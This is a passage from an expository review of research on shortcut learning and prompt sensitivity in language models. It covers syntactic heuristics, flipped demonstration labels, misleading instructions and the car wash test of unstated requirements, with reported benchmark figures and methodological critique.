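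A model may learn a shortcut even if it can represent the correct rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that chooses the rule with the shortest description consistent with its training data, so it chooses a shortcut that fits the data if the correct rule takes longer to describe. For example, if an intermediate result in a calculation always equals the final answer in training, a model can learn to copy it. The paper proves that such a model can be perfect on new problems of the same kind and still fail when given one of the steps to solve on its own.

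Training does not always end in a shortcut, however. Early on, language models can behave like n-gram counters, which predict from the last few words, but they often learn grammatical structure later. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how this depends on the training data. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as:

- *My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait.*
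- *Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?*

A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause. Only the second rule is correct English. For *My unicorn who doesn't sing does move*, the first rule gives *Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?*

The training questions never distinguished the two rules, and every model scored 100% on new questions of the same kind. On questions that do separate them, the correct rule scores 100% and the shortcut scores 0%. The researchers also had the models copy statements, to influence which rule they learned. When no statement had a clause like *who doesn't sing* between the subject and its verb, all 50 training runs failed to learn the correct rule. When every statement had one, the models strongly favoured the correct rule.

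The variety of the copied statements also mattered. When they had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the models applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. With at least 50, the models reliably learned it as a general rule. In between, accuracy on the separating questions rose and fell during training, and runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with different results. The experiment shows that training data can determine which rule a model learns. Because these models had a vocabulary of 72 words and learned from artificial sentences, it doesn't show which rules a large chatbot has learned.

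### When a simple rule is reasonable

A competent person might compute 98 × 34 as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34. This method relies on a fact of arithmetic and always gives the exact answer, so it isn't a shortcut in the sense used here, although *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it one. Rounding 248 × 4,012 to 250 × 4,000 is a heuristic because the result is approximate, but it's a sensible one for choosing between answers that are far apart.

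Zhuang and colleagues gave five fairly small models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice problems that arithmetic shortcuts make easier. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models used a shortcut in 20–39% of their answers to four-digit problems. When it asked for easy calculations and intuition, they used one in 68–86%. Long multiplication is also a valid method, so the low rate under the first prompt is not a sign of poor understanding. For eight-digit problems, though, the second prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 80% to 95%.

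A better sign of competence is whether a model uses a method only where it works. The researchers therefore included matched control problems with no useful shortcut, such as 47 × 40 in place of 98 × 34. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1-mini used shortcuts on 20% of the suitable four-digit problems and 1% of the controls. With the other prompt, which told the model to use only easy calculations, it used them on 68% of the suitable problems and 70% of the controls. That instruction may partly explain why the model became less selective. But when the researchers asked whether a problem had a faster solution, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every problem, including the controls.

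A cue can be spurious or relevant evidence, depending on how the model uses it. In SNLI, the word *animal* in the hypothesis correlates with entailment. A classifier that never sees the premise can only use this as a spurious correlation. But if the premise mentions a dog, a model that answers "entailment" because dogs are animals is reasoning correctly. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the easy examples could stop models from learning relations like this one.

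Similarly, a short distance is usually a good reason to walk, and a model that ignored distance would give bad advice about most errands. The mistake in the car wash case is to rely on distance even though the car has to be there. A test can check for this with a *minimal pair*, two prompts that differ in one small edit that changes the right answer. If someone is going 50 metres to a car wash, whether they should walk or drive depends on whether they want to buy a coffee there or clean the car. A model that always recommends walking or always recommends driving gets one of the two prompts wrong, so some tests of practical questions give credit only if both answers are right.

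### Other explanations for a wrong answer

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers never credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is enough to explain its success. Claiming that a model uses a shortcut requires similar care, because at least four other things can produce the same answers.

A model may fail an item because it lacks the necessary knowledge. If it doesn't know what *unless* means, it can't work out what follows from a sentence containing that word. Researchers can test the knowledge separately, as others had done for BERT's grammar. McCoy and colleagues also used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each grammatical pattern they needed. A model that guesses between two answers because it lacks the knowledge should get about half of the conflict items right, and its chance of getting ten out of ten wrong is 1 in 1,024. An accuracy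 far below 50% therefore suggests that the model is following a systematic rule.

The item may be ambiguous or confusing. After reading *As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic*, for example, some people say that Jerry played the violin. A human baseline shows how serious this problem is. Crowd workers who passed some simple checks scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well where the right answer was entailment (75%) and where it was not (77%), so their mistakes came from general difficulty. BERT's mistakes were almost all on items where the heuristics fail.

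The model may have memorized a test item. This can hide a shortcut, because a model that has already seen a conflict item with its answer can get it right without doing the task. Memorization can also look like a shortcut when researchers alter a well-known question and the model repeats the original answer. New items with different wording help rule out both possibilities.

Finally, the grader may be biased. Zhuang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to decide which answers contained an arithmetic shortcut, then had a person label 100 of them. The person's rates correlated with the model's at 0.85 but were generally higher, and the two differed by 18.7 percentage points on average. One reason is that GPT-4.1-mini often did not count rounding 4,770 to 4,800 as a shortcut. The 20–39% figure is therefore probably too low, though only one person labeled the answers.

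## Whether models follow what an instruction says

BERT had already learned which task to do in training before it was tested on the HANS questions. A chatbot has to work out the task from the prompt, where users normally describe it in an instruction. But a model can give correct answers without using the instruction if other parts of the prompt, such as the answer options, reveal the task. Researchers test for this by replacing the instruction with one for a different task, or with text that describes no task, and checking whether the answers change.

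### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

In an early experiment of this kind, Webson and Pavlick (2021, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*) wrote more than 30 prompts for the entailment task, with gaps for the premise and the hypothesis, and combined them with 13 sets of answer words, such as *yes* and *no*. The table shows one prompt of each kind, filled in with an invented pair of sentences.

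| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | *The dog slept by the door.* Are we justified in saying that "*An animal slept*"? |
| Moderately misleading | *The dog slept by the door.* Can that be paraphrased as: "*An animal slept*"? |
| Extremely misleading | *The dog slept by the door.* Is this a sports news? *An animal slept.* |
| Irrelevant | *The dog slept by the door.* If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "*An animal slept*"? |
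| None | *The dog slept by the door. An animal slept.* |

In the main experiments, the models also received between 4 and 256 solved examples. Most models trained on these examples, which changed their weights, but GPT-3, the largest, had 16 examples in its prompt instead. If models use an instruction to identify the task, they should need fewer examples with a good instruction than with an irrelevant one, such as a remark about soup stock.

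Webson and Pavlick found no practical difference between good and irrelevant instructions for any model or dataset. The results for misleading instructions were less consistent. T0, which its developers had trained on hundreds of written prompts for other tasks, learned more slowly from extremely misleading instructions but not from moderately misleading ones. ALBERT, a much smaller model, showed the opposite pattern. GPT-3 did about equally well with good, irrelevant and misleading instructions. All three models did much worse when the prompt contained only the two sentences, so the added text did have some effect.

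The choice of answer words affected performance more than the instruction did. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points lower when *no* meant entailment and *yes* meant non-entailment than when the meanings were the usual ones. With *cat* and *dog* as the answers, models often failed to reach 60% even after 64 examples. T0 learned faster from a prompt that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", with *yes* and *no* as the answers, than from a correct instruction with *cat* and *dog*. People would presumably find the correct instruction easier, since they would only have to learn which animal stands for which answer.

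The models learned more slowly when the answers were reversed, so they were sensitive to what *yes* and *no* usually mean. But they also learned much more slowly with *agree* and *disagree*, even though those words fit the question nearly as well. They seem to have depended on particular words as well as on their meaning.

Prompts without solved examples are a stricter test, because examples can reveal the task even if the instruction does not. Only the T0 models did much better than chance on these prompts. The T0 model with 3 billion weights did about equally well with good and misleading instructions. T0++, a larger version trained on more datasets, did better on average with good instructions than with any other kind. But when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, it scored 78%, the same as with a good instruction. Every sentence in the dataset is grammatical, so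 a model that judged grammar would have answered *yes* every time and scored 52.7%.

### How people respond to the same instructions

Webson and Pavlick had no human baseline and assumed that people would do badly without a useful instruction. One of their irrelevant prompts contains a complaint about word endings in Middle English. A model scored 72% with it, and they wrote that it was difficult to imagine a person doing the same. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave the prompt to people, who scored 79%.

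The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later study deliberately used easy items. But on the same items, T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 scored 75%. People, like models, seem to treat entailment as the default task when given two sentences and a useless instruction. The results for irrelevant instructions are therefore poor evidence that models process prompts differently from people.

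Misleading instructions did reveal a difference. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the stated task and entailment have opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second calls a female rabbit a buck. The answer is yes if the question is whether the sentences share many words, but no if it is whether the second follows from the first.

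The analysis covered 504 people, each of whom saw a single test item before any others. They mostly did the task in the instruction, while the models often judged entailment anyway. When the instruction asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, people always answered that question. T0++ and GPT-4 gave the entailment answer every time, and GPT-3.5 did so 60% of the time. Across all ten misleading instructions, GPT-4 (June 2023 version) came closest to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot between instructions. Each instruction had only five sentence pairs, so the results for any single instruction are rough.

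Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot with students who answered 32 questions and learned after each one whether their answer was right. One student was told to judge paraphrases, but the feedback followed the rules of entailment. The student soon noticed and began judging entailment. So people can also learn a task from examples that contradict the instruction, which makes the results with solved examples less surprising.

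These models date from 2023 or earlier. The invented-language experiments by Zimmerman and colleagues are newer evidence that a model can follow an instruction even when the requested output is statistically unusual.

### Examples with wrong labels

A prompt can also show a model what to do by giving solved examples, such as several film reviews labelled *positive* or *negative*, before a review without a label. Researchers call a model's use of such examples, without changing its weights, in-context learning. The name suggests that the model learns from the examples how the labels relate to the reviews.

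In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels on the examples in prompts with random ones. They tested six models, from a version of GPT-2 up to GPT-3. Across 26 datasets, random labels usually lowered scores by no more than five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3–16 points in most of the tested set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5–16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. The models had already learned the link between a glowing review and the word *positive* in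 pretraining.

The averages hide large differences between datasets, as *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) pointed out. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J was up to 80 percentage points lower when every label was wrong than when every label was right. To measure the effect more generally, the paper fitted a line to results from 17 datasets:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of examples with the correct label)

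The slope β₁ was about 0.31, so changing every label from right to wrong would lower the score by about 31 points. In a task with two labels, random labelling makes about half of them wrong, which would lower the score by about 15 points. That drop is several times the loss that Min and colleagues reported, though the two studies used different datasets and scores.

Where the slope was below 0.1, the models mostly struggled to do the task even with correct labels. A model that can't do a task has little accuracy to lose when the labels are wrong, so a low slope isn't evidence that it gets its answers from something other than the labels.

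Random labels also give a model no rule to follow, so falling back on the usual meaning of *positive* is reasonable. Flipped labels make a better test because they follow a consistent rule, with every good review labeled *negative* and every bad one *positive*. The researchers still score the answers against the true labels. A model that scores 90% with normal examples would drop to 10% if it followed the flipped ones perfectly, and would stay at 90% if it ignored them.

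In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), researchers from Google and two universities tested models on prompts whose examples had flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Small models barely changed their answers, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy dropped only to about chance. Before instruction tuning, Google's largest models also tended to follow the flipped labels, with accuracy as low as 31%, but the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions did not fall clearly below chance.

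The paper concludes that instruction tuning makes models rely more on what labels usually mean. This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

Later work mostly confirms that small models do poorly with flipped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Given eight correctly labeled examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of short film reviews correctly. Given eight examples with flipped labels, it scored 47.4%, with its answers split about evenly between the true and flipped labels.

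However, this test has no clear right answer. The prompt told the model to classify each review's sentiment as POS or NEG, but the examples contradicted this. Labeling a good review POS follows the instruction, while labeling it NEG follows the examples. A score near 50% shows that neither the instruction nor the examples consistently determined the answer, but it does not show that the model misunderstood what the user wanted, because the prompt asked for two incompatible things.

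Whether a model learns flipped labels depends on more than its size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion weights learned them on some tasks. Further training also helps. In one task from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When *yes* and *no* were swapped, models that only had examples in the prompt struggled severely, while fine-tuned models did much better.

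### Formatting and paraphrase

The experiments above change what a prompt asks for and check whether the answers change with it. Researchers can also change only the wording or layout and keep the meaning the same. The answers should then stay the same, and a model whose answers change is prompt-sensitive. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a dataset of slightly reworded prompts for studying this.

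On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, numbering the answer options instead of lettering them completely reversed the ranking of four open models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe this case in *Flaw or Artifact?*, but they suspect that the usual scoring methods cause much of such effects. One common method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers and ignores the text the model would write. Another searches the output for an exact string, so it misses correct answers that are worded differently.

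In one study, researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks in 12 formats. When they scored ARC-Challenge by comparing probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the format, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable across formats, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order is always the same.

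But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if a new format turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. To check for this, human annotators judged the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 formats. For 73% of the questions, a model was either right in all 12 formats or wrong in all 12. This was true of only 52% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge.

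Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers used greedy decoding. But a model can change its answer without misreading the question. If it gives two options almost the same probability, a trivial edit can change which one it outputs, and this should happen more often on hard questions.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from how answers are scored than from a flaw in the models. That seems right for benchmark averages, but someone who asks a single question could still get a wrong answer that a different wording would have avoided. The newest model in the study dates from April 2025, so current chatbots may be more consistent.

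### Grammar as a cue to the subject

If training questions about a subject tend to share a sentence pattern, a model could also infer the subject from an instruction's grammar and pay less attention to its words. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* using syntactic templates, recurring sequences of parts of speech that Shaib had earlier studied in model output. They illustrate their five prompt settings with a question about Paris.

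| Setting | Prompt | Keeps the template? | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

According to the paper, a model still answered "France" to the nonsense question *Quickly sit Paris clouded?* The model may have recognized the grammar of a geography question, or it may just associate Paris with France. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also put each pair of names into a template from a different subject. The model should still answer correctly if it relies on the association between the names, but not if it relies on the template.

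The main experiment used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, fine-tuned on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. A training example about countries would read *Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France*, and the model had to supply the last word.

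The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions after this training. The first number in each cell is for the template the model had seen with that type of fact, and the second is for a template from another type.

| Setting | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
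| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Replacing key words with antonyms hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. Using a template from another type of fact lowered accuracy by about 0.4 to 0.5 in the exact, synonym and antonym settings. The base versions of the models gave similar results. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to connect grammar with subject matter, and that this connection can override a prompt's meaning.

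The experiment shows that models can learn such a shortcut, but the researchers built the correlation into the training data. They also kept the wording neutral, so that no template mentioned countries or genres. A statement that Paris has a fundamental association with something doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a country, a river or a person. The template was the only cue to which fact the examples required, so it was sensible for a model to learn to use it.

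For the same reason, some of the answers counted as wrong are reasonable. One test prompt put Catalonia into a template for another type of fact, which produced a sentence about an association that links Catalonia "with its corresponding". The model continued with "province", and the researchers counted this as an error because the expected answer was Spain.

The antonym results are also less striking than they look. The antonym version of the country template says that the place "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment" with the other name. Lacking a detachment roughly means having an association, so the two reversals cancel out. Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, such as one that says the two names rarely connect, but they have no single right answer because many names rarely connect with any given place.

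The disfluent prompts are the best test of whether grammar alone produces the answer, because they keep little besides the sequence of parts of speech. If the models relied only on that sequence, their accuracy should have stayed near 0.9. No model scored above 0.28, so the example with *Quickly sit Paris clouded?* is not typical of the main experiment. The 13B model scored 0.84 on paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the template, compared with 0.13 on nonsense that fit the template.

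A likely explanation is that the models also used the short, common words. The exact country template and its antonym version both have *is*, *to*, *a* and *with* in the same positions. The nonsense version, which says that the place "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" something, shares only *to*. The models may therefore have learned a cue that combines grammar with familiar words. Testing a version that kept these short words and replaced all the others with nonsense would help separate the effects of grammar and familiar words.

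### The same test on existing models

The researchers then looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They took instructions, including some that ask whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, from FlanV2, a public collection of instruction-tuning data. For each tweet, they tried all the templates in their exact wording. They counted a template as in-domain for that tweet if it led to the right answer, and as cross-domain if it didn't. They then tested both groups in the other four settings. The table gives in-domain accuracy first and cross-domain accuracy second.

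| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.59 / 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.25 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.67 |

With synonyms, accuracy fell sharply between the two groups for OLMo-2-7B and both GPT models. With antonyms, the answers sometimes did not reflect the change in meaning. For example, when a prompt asked what the attitude of a tweet was *not*, GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive.

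Llama-4-Maverick showed no drop with synonyms. On a second task, judging entailment, its accuracy barely differed between the groups in any setting: 0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms, and 0.60 and 0.56 with nonsense instructions. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the answers. It could also have recognized the task from the two sentences and the answer options, as people did when given irrelevant instructions.

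The method itself produces some of the drop in the other models. The in-domain group contains only prompts that the model had just answered correctly, and the cross-domain group contains only prompts it had answered incorrectly. Swapping a few words for synonyms usually leaves an answer unchanged, so the model should do better on the in-domain group whether or not it associates grammar with a subject.

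The groups may also have been very small. Llama-4-Maverick's in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, as they would be if the groups contained only six and nine prompts. In groups that small, a single answer changes the score by more than 10 percentage points, and chance could explain many of the differences.

OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have trained on the two datasets, so the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They report that the effect can influence whether a model refuses a harmful request.

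Researchers could run a better version of this test on OLMo, because its instruction-tuning data is public. They could define the two groups by which templates went with which dataset in training, regardless of which prompts the model gets right. If accuracy still fell when a tweet appeared in an entailment template with an equally clear instruction, this would be good evidence that ordinary training produces the shortcut.

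## Requirements a prompt leaves unsaid

The user who asked chatbots about the car wash 50 metres away didn't mention that the car has to be there to be washed. He also took for granted that it was parked at home and would run. Advice that ignores conditions like these won't get the car clean.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners fill such gaps. He argued that people in a conversation share a purpose and expect each other to say what is relevant and to say enough. Listeners use this expectation to work out what a speaker conveys without stating it, which Grice called an *implicature*. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by implies that the garage is open, because the remark wouldn't help if it were closed. *The Car Wash Test* applies the same reasoning to the chatbot question. Since the user mentions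 no special circumstances, a listener should assume that the car is with the user and can be driven.

The requirement that the car be at the car wash follows from the goal and from how car washes work, and is not itself an implicature. A listener needs both this knowledge and the assumption about where the car is to see that the short distance doesn't matter.

### How distance affects the answer

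Li and colleagues measured how much this requirement affects a model's choice. They gave seven models with downloadable weights six phrasings of the question and computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers, without letting the models write anything first:

s = ln P(*walk*) − ln P(*drive*)

A positive score means that the model gives *walk* a higher probability than *drive*. At 100 metres, six of the seven models had positive scores in all six phrasings. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, which means *walk* is nine times as probable as *drive*, to 13.8, which means it is about a million times as probable. The seventh model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, gave *drive* the higher probability in every phrasing.

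The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. The best answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always *drive*, so a model that properly accounts for the requirement should score below zero at every distance. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving, car wash | Same, coffee shop |
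|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.8 | 26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9 | 8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.4 | 6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3 km | none |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

For every model, the preference for walking to the car wash faded gradually with distance, and the curve had much the same shape as the one for coffee (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97). The need to bring the car lowered the curve by 2.0 to 10.1 points on average, so the models switched to driving at shorter distances. But six of them still preferred walking when the car wash was close, and Qwen3-32B preferred it even at one kilometre.

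GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because its curve started lower, although distance affected its score in much the same way. When the errand was to replace a flat tyre, the requirement lowered the curve by only 0.5 points, and the model preferred walking to a tyre shop 10 or 50 metres away.

These scores are a rough guide to what a user would see, since chatbots normally write more than one word. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to a coffee shop even at 100 kilometres. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich let models explain their choice, and GPT-OSS-120B answered *drive* in only one of ten runs.

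In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that the phrase about distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the phrase about the goal. In the revised version, this ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and how they altered the phrases. The largest ratios mostly come from changing 100 metres to 100 kilometres, which is a much bigger change than making the wording vaguer. The researchers now treat the ratio only as a rough ranking.

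An unstated requirement can also determine a model's answer. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price tested. When the user had to bring home something too large to carry, four of six recommended driving at every distance tested.

### Five hundred prompts

Li and colleagues wrote 500 everyday prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark, to test whether the problem extends beyond car washes. They gave each prompt to 14 models ten times. Of the prompts, 142 are basic scenarios in which a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement. The models answered these correctly 84.2% of the time on average, but their accuracy depended on the kind of requirement.

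| Unstated requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method must be physically able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station won't repair tyres | 83.9% |
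| A step or time limit must be met | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |

When an object had to be present, accuracy ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first version of the paper emphasized that no model exceeded 75%, but that figure counts a prompt as correct only if all ten answers are right, and it combines the basic scenarios with prompts that have no hidden requirement.

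In 19 scenarios, the researchers also varied the strength of the tempting cue. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one. In the car wash scenario, the strong version puts the car wash 50 metres from the front door, and the weak version puts it about two miles away. At two miles, driving is a sensible choice even for someone who forgets that the car has to be there, so the higher accuracy may not come from better reasoning.

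The benchmark also includes versions without the requirement, in which the tempting answer is correct. Models got 73.9% of these right, but the rewrites changed too much to isolate the requirement's effect. For example, the car wash scenario became an errand to collect a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions also differed in length by about ten words on average. Another model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers, and people agreed with its grades less often when the requirement was absent.

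### Scoring both sides of a pair

Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In an invented example, a user asks how to get to a tyre shop across the street, with their car parked at home in one prompt and already at the shop in the other. The two prompts in each pair differ in length by at most two words. Human raters had to prefer opposite answers, and two other people had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed. In July 2026, the researchers gave these prompts to ten models seven times each, with two options to choose from, so they did not need a model to grade the answers.

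Call the answer that the requirement would make necessary, such as *drive*, the cautious answer. *Selectivity* measures how much more often a model gives this answer when the requirement actually holds:

S = P(cautious answer | requirement holds) − P(cautious answer | requirement does not hold)

Claude Opus 4.6 gave the cautious answer 100% of the time when the requirement held and 18% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is the difference between these rates, 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always gave the cautious answer would have a selectivity of 0.

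Both models would score 100% on a test containing only prompts where the requirement holds. Over both halves of the pairs, accuracy is (1 + S)/2, or 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for the imaginary model.

| | Cautious answer when the requirement holds | Cautious answer when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
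| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models were more accurate when the requirement held than when it didn't, so the first column alone overstates each model's overall accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. That column also ranks GPT-5.4 above Qwen3-32B, although GPT-5.4 gave the cautious answer more often when there was no reason to and has lower selectivity.

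Models won't necessarily show this tendency on every test. On the 500 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B was right 70.6% of the time when the requirement held and 87.2% when it didn't, whereas on CORE-100 it did better when the requirement held. The two tests differ in wording, answer format and grading, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the reversal.

The models again had the most trouble with requirements that an object be present. Across the ten models, the probability of the cautious answer was 0.73 in the 16 scenarios where such a requirement held, compared with 0.92 or more for every other kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right, but GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout 28%.

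The models that missed requirements did better when the prompt stated them. Accuracy was higher with an added clause naming the requirement than with an irrelevant clause of similar length, by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. So these models could use the requirement but often failed to supply it themselves. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) found signs of the requirement inside two open models that sometimes failed to act on it.

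### Comparing models with people

The human raters' selectivity is 0.867, below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.876. The difference is tiny, since a single scenario can change selectivity by 0.01.

The human figure is also biased upward, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version, so human selectivity could not fall below 0.6 on any scenario in the test. Some raters had also seen earlier versions of scenarios that the researchers later revised. A new group of people would probably score lower, and more of the models might then match or exceed them.

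For the original car wash question, Wunderlich reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose *drive*. They answered on an online platform that gave them two options and no further context. This is a better estimate of how often people miss the unstated requirement when answering quickly, but they weren't asked the paired question about going 50 metres for a coffee, so we don't know how many would have chosen *drive* for that too.

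Despite its high selectivity, DeepSeek V4 Pro did poorly on a harder kind of test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* contains 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to continue with the plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 14.4% of the items, and the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8%.

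Part of the difference comes from the scoring. In 33.2% of the items, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, which counted as a failure. The researchers also selected versions that a strong model had failed, so the pass rates do not estimate how well models handle ordinary requests. Without a matching set of plans that work, a model that objected to every plan would get a high score.

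### Prompts meant to fix the problem

Adding instructions can greatly change how often a model answers the car wash question correctly. Without added instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly in 20 runs. Jo raised this to 85% by having the model set out the situation, task, action and result before it answered. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions alone produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they were placed inside a longer prompt of the kind used in a real product, accuracy was between 0% and 30%.

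Neither study tested a version where walking is correct. The instructions may have made the models work out what the errand required, or made them more likely to choose *drive* in general.

Li and colleagues checked for this by adding three kinds of instruction to the prompts in CORE-100:

- think step by step
- list the conditions that must be true for the goal to succeed
- break the goal into the steps or resources it needs

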